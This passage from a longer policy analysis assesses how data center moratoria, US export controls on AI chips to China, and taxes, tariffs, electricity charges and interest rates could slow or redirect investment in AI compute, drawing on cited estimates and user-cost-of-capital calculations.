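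Most of the reduction would also be temporary, because developers could start the delayed projects when the pause ended. Construction might then rise above its previous trend for a while. A pause would permanently reduce capacity only if developers or their lenders gave up on projects during the pause, or if the rules that followed made some projects unprofitable.

### Arguments over pauses

Supporters of pauses mainly want time to write rules before developers build. Carrie Hamblen, a state senator in New Mexico, says companies are rushing into communities because no laws govern data centers there. Rules may be easier to apply before a project has contracts and workers. Kristina Ortez, who is helping to draft New Mexico's rules, thinks the process could take 18 to 24 months. Without a pause, a state would keep approving data centers under existing rules during that time.

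Critics reply that a state can write rules without stopping construction. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, argue for holding companies accountable. A pause can even distract from that work. Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed New Mexico's moratorium, worries that some of its new supporters will use it to pass weaker rules. But what happened in Illinois supports the case for a pause. Its legislators tried to regulate without one and failed to pass a bill in either of their 2026 sessions. Because construction continued, the industry had less reason to want a quick agreement.

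About three-quarters of voters oppose a new data center in their own community, including majorities in both Republican and Democratic states, according to the Associated Press's voter poll. But only about a quarter called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, so politicians who promise restrictions may find it easy to drop those promises later.

Opponents say that pauses cost communities tax revenue and payments from technology companies. This argument was the reason for Maine's veto, and it is strongest where a town has a specific project and few other prospects. A legislature can exempt such projects, but doing so weakens the pause. A delayed project would still bring the community most of the money later, unless the developer goes elsewhere.

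Dorsey and Wagoner argue that developers will go to places with more predictable rules, such as Texas and Florida. Texas began its own pause about a month after they wrote this, which shows how quickly a state's rules can change. Their general point still holds, because Rystad Energy finds that about half of the capacity it expects but developers have not yet started is in states with no statewide pause and no change of regulator, led by Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana. The politics could change in those states too, as a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year moratorium in October.

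As in Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands, the relocation of data center projects matters less to the officials who impose a pause than to someone who wants to slow AI investment overall.

### Courts and federal land

Courts can also end a pause. American law generally does not let a local government exclude a lawful business entirely, so lawyers expect permanent bans to fail and towns mostly choose temporary ones. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that courts often accept a moratorium of up to about 12 months if officials use the time to write rules. Courts look more closely at longer or open-ended moratoria, especially if officials never finish the work they used to justify the pause.

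Developers can challenge a local moratorium by arguing that the town lacked the authority to adopt it, that it defines data centers so broadly that it covers small server rooms, or that it treats data centers worse than comparable industries. A developer with a project under way can also argue that the town has taken its property without compensation. That argument depends largely on whether the project has progressed far enough to gain legal protection, known as vested rights. Some states grant these rights only after physical work has begun, even if the developer owns the land and holds a permit. Data center developers spend heavily on land, engineering and power contracts before then, so they could lose a lot of money before gaining any protection.

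Courts have issued few decisions on these pauses so far. In Eagan, Minnesota, a developer is challenging a moratorium on large electrical service, arguing that only the state's utility regulator can control electricity demand. Developers have also sued Hill County, Texas, and the city of Urbana, Ohio, in federal court. All three lawsuits were filed between late May and mid-June 2026. If the developers win, other towns may shorten or withdraw their pauses. But a lawsuit can take as long as the moratorium, so a town may get a year's delay even if it would have lost in court.

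Building on federal land is another way around state and local rules. The Trump administration wants to turn former uranium enrichment plants into combined data center and power plant sites, according to PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. Local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own property, so a town loses one of its easiest ways to stop a project. It is less certain how far zoning binds a private company that leases the land.

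States keep some control even there. Ohio, for example, has yet to decide on the gas plant in Piketon. The state's next governor wants data centers to meet certain conditions, including supplying their own energy. Piketon's plans already include this, so the project could qualify even under her moratorium.

If the developers built all 10 GW at Piketon, that site alone could replace nearly two-thirds of the 15.6 GW that a one-year pause might remove. But they plan to open it in phases from 2028, and few federal sites have comparable space and power connections. For the next two or three years, federal land could let some very large projects avoid state and local pauses, but most developers would still need a state willing to approve theirs.

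## Export controls on chips

Export controls are the clearest case of a government denying AI compute to companies that want to buy it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The controls have reduced how much compute Chinese companies get for their money. Their effect on spending is less clear. Tencent's capex barely grew in 2025, when it was short of chips, but nearly tripled in the first nine months of 2026. The controls have probably not lowered the world's total compute so far, because other buyers have been waiting for the same chips.

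### Thresholds, licenses and machines

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which products companies need a license to export. Its main measure for AI chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporters need a license to send China any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also need one for some slower chips that have high performance for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them.

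When BIS applies a presumption of denial, it refuses a license unless the exporter can show a strong reason to grant one. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application separately. BIS also claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, which include nearly all advanced chips from TSMC in Taiwan.

Other controls limit China's ability to make its own chips. American companies need a license to sell Chinese factories tools for making advanced chips, and Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of similar machines. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, has never been allowed to ship them to China. Since December 2024, exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China have also required a license.

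| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | Tighter thresholds, after Nvidia sold China versions of its chips with slower connections; controls extend to Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing; BIS announces in May that it will not enforce it |
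| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay just below the 2023 thresholds; sales resume that summer |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X |
| November 2026 | Controls on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad; BIS formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

### The H200 licenses and China's own restrictions

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese buyers the H200, a chip now two generations behind its newest. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers or take production capacity from them. The chips also had to pass independent tests in the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff on them.

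Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips and received approval for nearly 880,000, according to licensing data described in Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Alibaba wanted about 950,000 and received permission for 75,000, while Tencent got all 150,000 it had asked for.

Few of the approved chips reached Chinese data centers, because Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. In July, the head of BIS told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China approved its first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November,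 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

That figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company booked $2.4 billion from these sales in the three months to October, and they made up less than 1% of its data center revenue in the quarter before. Even if all the money came from the chips in Hong Kong, they would have cost less than $6,000 each, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales, or the count is too high.

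Nvidia announced on November 17, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, including those the US had approved. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused the deliveries anyway, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Chinese policy was the binding constraint on sales of the approved chips in 2026, but American controls may have prompted that policy. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again a few months later, and a government that expects its companies to be cut off has reason to move them to other suppliers early. Nobody can say how much Beijing would have discouraged Nvidia purchases if the United States had never restricted them.

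### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can use one in another country over the internet. The October 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly cover renting chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had also advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, since the customer received no goods, software or technology, according to guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

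Some of the data center growth in Johor, which neighbors Singapore, probably came from Chinese demand that US export controls had displaced. Singapore's pause on data centers may therefore have pushed less growth to Johor than it appears.

Estimates of how much compute China rents are fairly consistent. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented compute at about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, and at a third (about 1.2 million H100 equivalents) of the supply suitable for training the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimated 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. But these estimates come from models of an industry that publishes little about its customers. In April, ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third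 of all Chinese compute, then lowered it after rebuilding its model.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to a foreign data center that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already in place if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Separately, exporters need a license to send any advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

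BIS combines the capacity of data centers that work together, but a provider could still offer 700 H100s at each of many unconnected sites. This would suit inference (running finished models) much better than training, which needs many closely connected chips. Data centers in the United States are also not covered yet, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

Whether the rule works depends on enforcement, which is uncertain. BIS will review applications case by case and has not said what it will consider. Its legal authority is also open to challenge. BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. Rhodium Group (*Recursive Self-Denial*, 2026) thinks US controls are more likely to follow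 a middle path between robust enforcement and deals with China than to take either direction.

### What Chinese companies spent

Tencent offers the best evidence that a chip shortage can hold back spending. According to its annual results, its capex rose from 23.9 billion yuan in 2023 to 76.8 billion in 2024. In 2025 it rose only to about 79 billion. In November 2025, Tencent told investors it would spend less than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. It also said the shortage was limiting its cloud business because it was keeping chips for its own use instead of renting them out, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*.

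Spending then rose sharply while the controls were still in force. The table gives capex in billions of yuan. Alibaba's 2025 figure is calculated from the growth it reported.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 13.0 | 52.8 | 81.4 | 527% |
| Alibaba | about 31.5 | 67.8 | 50.5 | 60% |

Tencent's capex growth looks so extreme partly because the shortage had depressed the earlier quarter. But the company still spent 166 billion yuan ($25 billion) in the first nine months, more than twice what it spent in all of 2025, and its third-quarter capex was far above the 55 billion yuan that analysts had expected, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Alibaba spent over 118 billion yuan in two quarters, nearly twice the average pace of the three-year, 380-billion-yuan plan it had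 announced.

ByteDance is privately held and does not publish its capex. Goldman Sachs projected that ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent would together spend about $102 billion in 2026 (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Alibaba and Tencent are on course to spend about $70 billion, assuming that each spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third and that Alibaba spent the same amount in the first. That would leave about $30 billion for ByteDance and Baidu. This estimate is probably too low, because Tencent has spent more than analysts expected since Goldman made its projection.

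After the November rule, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the most direct evidence so far that a policy might reduce compute investment. In September the company had planned to expand its data centers to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032. On November 19, Wu said Alibaba might lower that target because of changes in governments' compute policies, and that its capex could fall somewhat, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. The Straits Times' *Alibaba’s AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls* reports that part of the plan had depended on building in Southeast Asia.

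Any cut would come late, and its size is unknown. Wu also said that Alibaba would invest most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028, because it will be buying more chips from its own design unit, T-Head (饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). At about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, Epoch AI's figure, giving up 5 of the 20 gigawatts would save $150 billion over six years, or $25 billion a year. That is about 2.5% of what companies and governments worldwide spent on data centers in 2026.

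Tencent expects its capital spending to stay near its 2026 peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

### Less compute for the money

A company's capex can rise while the amount of compute it obtains falls behind. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule would delay the next version of the company's Hunyuan model and "sets everyone back in China". Tencent announced the 527% increase in capex the same week.

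Higher prices account for some of the difference. Alibaba said its spending had grown partly because chip components cost more and because AI agents require more ordinary processors. Tencent also pays for compute long before it can use it. Its third-quarter free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan but would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for compute, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026), which implies advance payments of 86 billion yuan ($13 billion). Tencent counts these payments in its operating cash flow, so at least some of them are probably for rented capacity and are additional to capex. If part of the money went to data centers abroad, Tencent may have paid for compute that the November rule will prevent it from using.

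Comparisons with the United States show a much larger gap in compute than in money.

| 2026 | China | United States | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the largest companies | $102 billion | $764 billion | 7.5 times |
| Compute for training AI | not given | not given | about 16 times |
| Output of advanced AI chips, in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 | 62,000–160,000 (Huawei only) | 6.89 million | 43–111 times |

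The first two rows suggest that Chinese companies get about half as much training compute per dollar as American ones. The comparison is rough because the capex figures cover one year and a few companies, while the compute figures cover chips from several years and include rented ones. The third row uses Institute for Progress estimates, cited by Feith in a paper for the Hudson Institute, and counts chips designed by American companies as US output even though most are made in Taiwan. The Institute for Progress advocates stricter controls, but Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about Huawei, estimating, according to ServerNews, that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of those shipped by Nvidia.

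China's total compute is still growing quickly. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected it to rise from 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with American designs providing about 65%. It expected 1.8 million of the 4.2 million increase to come from renting compute abroad. If the rule blocked all growth in renting and nothing replaced it, China's compute would grow by 52% instead of 91%. If the rule also ended existing rentals, growth would fall to 30%.

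### Stockpiles, smuggling and Chinese chips

Stockpiling lets a company keep growing for a while after a control takes effect, though the stockpiled chips lose value as better ones arrive. Analysts at Nomura think Alibaba and ByteDance can cope with the new rule better than smaller AI developers, partly because of the GPUs they already have. Tencent's unexpectedly high spending in the months before the rule fits stockpiling and ordinary demand for AI services equally well. Stockpiling is plausible because Congress had been debating remote access since at least January, but Tencent has not said how many chips it holds in reserve.

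Smuggling is harder to measure because the people involved hide it. Fortune reported on one case worth $2.5 billion, enough to buy about 31,000 GPUs at the $80,500 that Lee and Greenbaum assume for a current GPU and its share of a server. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. Chinese companies can't legally import these chips, so the developers must have rented or smuggled them. His evidence doesn't show which, so it can't be used to estimate how many chips were smuggled.

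Some buyers may also get licensed chips through front companies. BIS approved H200 sales to New Matrix, but The New York Times found the company's building near Beijing empty, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

Chinese AI developers also benefit from chips they neither own nor rent. Many let anyone download their models for free. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how data centers outside China run these models on American chips for their own customers. The developers can therefore reach users abroad without paying for the compute.

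Domestic chips are the most important substitute in the long run. They already seem adequate for inference. Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, said the company could run its models on a "surprisingly limited number" of them and expected no effect on its cloud business. Training is harder. Wu said T-Head's current chips can train very large models, but he has an interest in saying so because Alibaba plans to take T-Head public. Feith writes that Huawei's newest chip is still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

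The main obstacle for Chinese chipmakers is producing enough chips. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main bottleneck, and both the American license requirement and the worldwide shortage restrict China's supply of it. The November rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. Even so, Huawei has brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. Caixin reports that Alibaba expects its chip unit, T-Head, to provide most of its additional AI compute after 2027 and will invest heavily to increase production.

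### Slower investment or a domestic industry?

Tencent's flat capex in 2025 and Alibaba's possible retreat from its 20-gigawatt target support the view that the controls slow Chinese investment. So do the license applications, since BIS did not approve about 2.5 million of the chips Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell to China. At $15,000 each, the price that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes for an H100 equivalent, those chips would have cost about $38 billion, more than a third of the four Chinese companies' projected capex for 2026. This figure is closer to an upper limit on lost investment than an estimate of it, because the buyers may have asked for more chips than they needed and Beijing might have kept the chips out anyway.

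The opposing view is that export controls redirect companies' spending rather than reduce it. Lau expects the controls to "speed up" the development of China's chip industry, and Alibaba plans to invest more in domestic compute and its suppliers. Heffernan cites estimates that capex is growing by more than 80% at Chinese companies and about 76% at their American rivals. The controls could even increase a company's spending if it needs more of the weaker domestic chips to do the same work.

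Chinese AI companies' finances complicate both arguments. Chan told a congressional committee that these companies lack compute because of limited capital as well as export controls. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Alibaba spent 34.5 billion yuan more than it took in during the third quarter, and its market value has fallen by more than half in a year. Chinese companies would therefore probably spend much less than American ones even if they could buy any chip they wanted, so the gap in capex does not measure the effect of the controls.

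The two views fit different periods. When a control first takes effect, companies lose chips they had counted on and domestic factories cannot replace them, so spending falls short of plans, as Tencent's did in 2025. Spending recovers once companies find other chips. If Wu's forecast is right, Alibaba will go through the same sequence again. Its cloud revenue grew by 53% in the third quarter of 2026. He expects growth to slow to 30–45% in 2027 and return to 50% or more by 2028, when T-Head will be producing more chips.

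Some of the redirected money also leaves compute investment. Money Alibaba spends on chip production adds compute only when the factory's chips reach a data center, which may take years. Total investment in China's AI industry could therefore rise while the amount of compute its companies install grows more slowly.

### Where the denied chips go

When Nvidia can't sell a chip to China, it can still sell it to other buyers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. That would be 10–14% of that revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because Nvidia had a backlog of orders for its newest chips. She had reason to reassure investors, but her claim is consistent with the shortages of packaging and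 memory.

While the shortage lasts, the controls therefore mainly move compute from Chinese companies to others, and leakage in terms of world investment is close to 100%. The same applies to rented chips. If a data center in Malaysia loses its Chinese customers, the GPUs stay there, and the owner can look for new customers while rents are rising.

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are an exception only while they are unused. An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, so if the 600,000 figure is right, these chips equal 13% of all the compute available to China. They are idle because Beijing will not admit them and Nvidia has not sold them elsewhere, but that could change within weeks.

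Controls on chipmaking machines are more likely to lower world compute than controls on finished chips or memory. A Chinese factory that cannot get the right tools makes fewer advanced chips, and no other factory automatically makes up for them. The effect would be smaller if TSMC or another manufacturer bought the machines instead. While high-bandwidth memory is scarce, any that does not go to China goes into other companies' chips.

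When supply catches up with demand, perhaps in 2028 or later, Nvidia may no longer find other buyers for everything it could have sold to China. Chip controls could then reduce world investment by up to the amount of the lost Chinese orders. But by then China may be making far more of its own chips. If the controls have led it to build extra factories, the world could end up with more capacity to make AI chips than it would have had without the controls.

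## Taxes, tariffs, electricity charges and interest rates

Governments can also slow investment by making compute more expensive. Most measures that US governments have tried or proposed would each raise the yearly cost of a data center by 2% to 7%. If AI companies respond to cost about as strongly as large companies have in the past, each measure would reduce investment by 2% to 13%, but spending has been growing by more than half each year. Halving investment would take a cost increase of roughly 41% to 100%. Companies that build with borrowed money are more vulnerable, but they account for a small part of total investment.

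### The user cost of capital

The purchase price of a server is a poor guide to what it costs a company, because servers lose their value within years and tax deductions return part of the price. Economists therefore use the user cost of capital, the yearly cost of holding an asset:

*c* = *p*(*r* + *d*)(1 − *tz*) / (1 − *t*)

Here *c* is the user cost, *p* is the purchase price, *r* is the yearly cost of finance, *d* is the share of its value the asset loses each year, and *t* is the tax rate on profits. *z* is the present value of the tax deductions a company gets for each dollar it spends on the asset. Later deductions count for less because the company has to wait for the money. The asset is worth buying if it brings in at least *c* a year before tax.

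Under the normal US schedule, a company deducts 20% of the price of computers in the first year, then 32%, 19.2%, 11.5%, 11.5% and 5.8%. Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, discount these deductions at 7% a year, which gives

*z* = 0.20 + 0.32/1.07 + 0.192/1.07² + 0.115/1.07³ + 0.115/1.07⁴ + 0.058/1.07⁵ ≈ 0.89

At the US tax rate of 21%, the tax term (1 − *tz*) / (1 − *t*) is then (1 − 0.21 × 0.89) / 0.79, or about 1.03. If the company can deduct the whole price immediately, *z* is 1 and the tax term is 1, as if there were no tax on the investment. Immediate deduction therefore lowers the user cost of a server by about 3%.

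How much a rise in the user cost reduces investment depends on the elasticity, the percentage by which investment falls when the user cost rises by 1%. With a constant elasticity *e*, multiplying the user cost by *k* multiplies investment by *k*^(−*e*). If the elasticity is 1, the user cost has to rise by 11% to cut investment by a tenth and by 100% to halve it. If the elasticity is 2, the required increases are 5% and 41%.

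### How strongly companies respond

The best evidence comes from changes in tax law. Zwick and Mahon studied bonus depreciation, which let American companies immediately deduct part of the price of new equipment in 2001–2004 and 2008–2010. Using tax data from over 120,000 companies, they compared industries that gained a lot from the rule because they buy long-lived equipment with industries that gained little because they buy short-lived equipment such as computers. They estimate that the rule raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% in the first period and 16.9% in the second, relative to other investment.

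Later studies examined the 2017 tax law, which cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and allowed full immediate deduction of equipment.

| Study | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zwick and Mahon, all companies | 1.6 | Investment as a share of existing capital |
| Zwick and Mahon, largest companies | roughly 0.5–1 | Investment as a share of existing capital |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, 2017 law | 0.52 | Investment as a share of existing capital |
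| Hartley and colleagues, 2017 law | 2.11 | Percentage change in investment |

The estimate of 0.52 is from *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick, 2024). The estimate of 2.11 is from *Firm Investment and the User Cost of Capital* (Hartley, Hassett and Rauh, 2026), which describes it as about three times the response the Congressional Budget Office assumes.

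These estimates differ less than they seem to. An estimate of 0.52 means that when the tax term falls by 1%, a company's yearly investment rises by 0.52% of the value of its existing capital. If the company normally invests 10% of that value each year, its investment rises by about 5%. AI companies invest a much larger share. Alphabet expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and had roughly $370 billion of technical infrastructure in June, including unfinished projects, so it is investing more than half the value of its existing capital. At that rate, an estimate of 0.52 corresponds to an elasticity of about 1, and the range of estimates for the largest companies corresponds to elasticities between 1 and 2.

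Estimates for the whole economy fall in a similar range. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues conclude from several studies that the 2017 law raised total corporate investment in buildings and equipment by about 11%. *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the law raises domestic capital by 7% in the long run. The average tax term fell by about 4.5 percentage points, which would imply elasticities of about 2.4 for investment and 1.6 for capital. Both elasticities are probably too high, because the law also changed the taxation of foreign income in ways that encouraged investment at home.

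AI companies may respond less strongly, for two reasons. Zwick and Mahon found that companies with fast-growing sales responded less than others, probably because they were going to invest anyway. They also cite evidence that tax credits for equipment have pushed up equipment prices, which limited how much extra equipment companies bought. A tax on compute could do the reverse and lower pre-tax prices. While chips and memory are scarce, their makers could absorb much of the tax by accepting lower profits, and companies would buy nearly as many chips as before.

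These estimates also come from cost changes of a few percent, mostly reductions, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a tax doubled the cost of compute.

### What each measure adds to the cost

The table shows estimates of how much different measures would raise the yearly cost of a data center. Based on Epoch AI's figures for prices and lifespans, computing hardware accounts for about 80% of the yearly capital cost. The last two columns assume that companies pay the whole increase themselves.

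| Measure | Increase in yearly cost | Fall in investment, elasticity 1 | Fall in investment, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending immediate deduction of hardware | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 9% higher prices for buildings and power equipment | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| 4% tax on data center revenue | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Building a power plant for the site | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 6% sales tax on hardware | 5% | 5% | 9% |
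| Interest rates one percentage point higher | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| Doubling the price of electricity | 7% | 7% | 13% |
| 25% tariff on all computing hardware | 20% | 17% | 31% |

Several small measures could add up. Excluding the hardware tariff and the power plant, which overlaps with the electricity price, the other six measures together would raise costs by about 28% and reduce investment by 22% to 39%. If spending would otherwise grow by 60% a year, that would delay it by six months to a year.

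### Full expensing in the 2025 tax law

The largest recent change in US tax policy made compute cheaper. In July 2025, Congress restored full expensing, which lets companies deduct the whole price of equipment immediately (Congressional Research Service, *Marginal Effective Tax Rates*, 2025). Without the new law, they could have deducted only 40% immediately in 2025 and 20% in 2026 (House Ways and Means Committee, *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Fuels America’s Economic Growth*, 2025). Compared with the old rule for 2026, full expensing lowers the user cost of servers by 2.3%.

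Its effect on first-year cash is much larger. A company that buys $30 billion of hardware for a one-gigawatt data center can pay about $5 billion less tax in the first year than it would under the normal depreciation schedule. It pays most of that back through higher taxes in later years, so the lasting benefit is only about $0.7 billion, or 1.6% of the data center's $44 billion cost.

The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* estimates that permanent expensing, together with changes to the treatment of research and interest costs, would raise US investment by 1.5% in 2035. An effect of that size would be too small to detect in the accounts of the four largest hyperscalers, whose capex grew by 66% in 2025.

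Only companies with taxable profits get the tax savings from expensing immediately. Others must carry the deduction forward, and Zwick and Mahon found that these companies did not measurably respond to bonus depreciation. Repealing expensing would therefore hurt Microsoft more than a loss-making neocloud.

### Tariffs and the exemption for chips

Tariffs have mostly raised the price of the less expensive parts of a data center. In March 2025, a Wood Mackenzie analyst calculated that US trade measures would raise prices by 8–9% for power transformers, 6–7% for switchgear and cable, and 3–4% for circuit breakers (Niquette, 2025, *Trump loves AI but his tariffs ramp up costs for data centers*). Even if everything except the computing hardware became 9% more expensive, the total price of a data center would rise by only about 3%.

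A 25% tariff on the hardware itself would matter more, adding $7.5 billion, or 17%, to the price of a one-gigawatt data center. But in April 2025 the Trump administration exempted servers and semiconductors from its broadest tariffs. The 25% tariff it introduced in January 2026 applies to H200 chips bound for China, but not to chips imported for American data centers. These exemptions removed most of the effect tariffs could have had on AI investment.

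The head of a builders' association told Niquette that demand was so strong that "the vast majority of projects will proceed regardless of policy changes". Spending kept rising, but that does not show what it would have been without the tariffs. A 3% increase in cost might have reduced investment by 3–6%, which would be hard to detect amid growth of 66%.

### State tax breaks

Many states exempt data centers from sales tax on servers and other equipment. A 6% sales tax would add $1.8 billion, or 4%, to the price of a one-gigawatt data center, and the owner would pay the tax again each time it replaced the chips. In the Carnegie model, losing typical state tax breaks reduces the value of a US data center by about 3%.

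States began withdrawing these breaks in 2026. According to *Data Center Legislation*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, Arizona suspended new tax incentives for three years from July 1, and Illinois paused new incentive agreements on the same date. Ohio stopped accepting new exemption requests, and Maine barred data centers from its business development incentives. Pennsylvania kept its equipment exemption but now requires new applicants to meet standards on energy, transparency and local hiring. The firm counts freezes in at least 12 states.

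So far these freezes have probably moved more investment than they have prevented. Most apply only to new applications, so projects with existing agreements keep their tax breaks, and a new project can go to a state that still offers them. If most states withdrew their exemptions, developers would have fewer places to go, and the freezes would work more like a national tax of 4%. The freezes are too recent to show an effect on construction.

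### Electricity charges

Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Most new charges are meant only to recover the costs that data centers impose on the grid, and they usually raise the centers' electricity bills by much less than 100%.

Ohio requires large power users to pay 85% of the capacity costs they create, according to *Data Centers Face Growing Policy Headwinds*, a report by the investment bank Jefferies. The charge deters developers from reserving power they may never use. Jefferies reports that requests for large connections have fallen in several regions with stricter rules. This is the clearest measured response to any of these charges, but developers often apply for the same project in several places, so requests could fall by half without any change in construction.

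Other states have followed with different rules. In May 2026, Florida and Tennessee stopped utilities from passing the cost of data center infrastructure on to households. Oklahoma required separate electricity rates for large data centers. New Jersey lets data centers reduce what they owe by paying for efficiency programs and storage for other customers. McGuireWoods reports that Virginia introduced the first state tax on data centers' electricity use.

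Pennsylvania's standards are among the most expensive. Developers who accept them for projects above 25 megawatts must pay all the capital costs of the generation and grid upgrades they need. Those who reject them face a slower permit process. As in Ireland, new generation at $2,500 per kilowatt would add about 8% to the purchase price of roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, but only about 4% to the yearly cost, because a power plant lasts much longer than a chip. Veluppillai and Painter (2026), in *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*, expect such conditions to raise costs and remove speculative projects, but to have much less effect than a moratorium.

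Federal measures have been weaker. In March 2026 hyperscalers signed a voluntary pledge to build, bring or buy all the energy their data centers consume. A House committee unanimously approved the Ratepayer Protection Act in July. Critics say it would only require state regulators to hold hearings and consider cost-sharing standards, not to adopt them, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*, which is sympathetic to the Democrats. If they are right, the bill would add no cost until a state chose to act, which states can already do. The December 2026 permitting law is firmer because it requires new data centers to have a plan to pay for the extra demand they cause or to supply their own power.

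### Interest rates in 2026

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates to between 3.75% and 4% in September 2026 to reduce inflation. AI investment had helped to raise inflation by adding to demand for chips, equipment and workers. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in October, when most investors expected another increase in December.

Higher interest rates raise the yearly cost of chips proportionally less than that of buildings, because chips lose value faster. If a server loses 20% of its value each year and finance costs 7%, its yearly cost before tax is 27 cents per dollar invested, and a one-point rise in the interest rate increases that cost by less than 4%. A building that loses 4% a year costs 11 cents per dollar, so the same rise increases its cost by about 9%. Because most AI investment goes into chips, it should respond less to interest rates than housing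 does.

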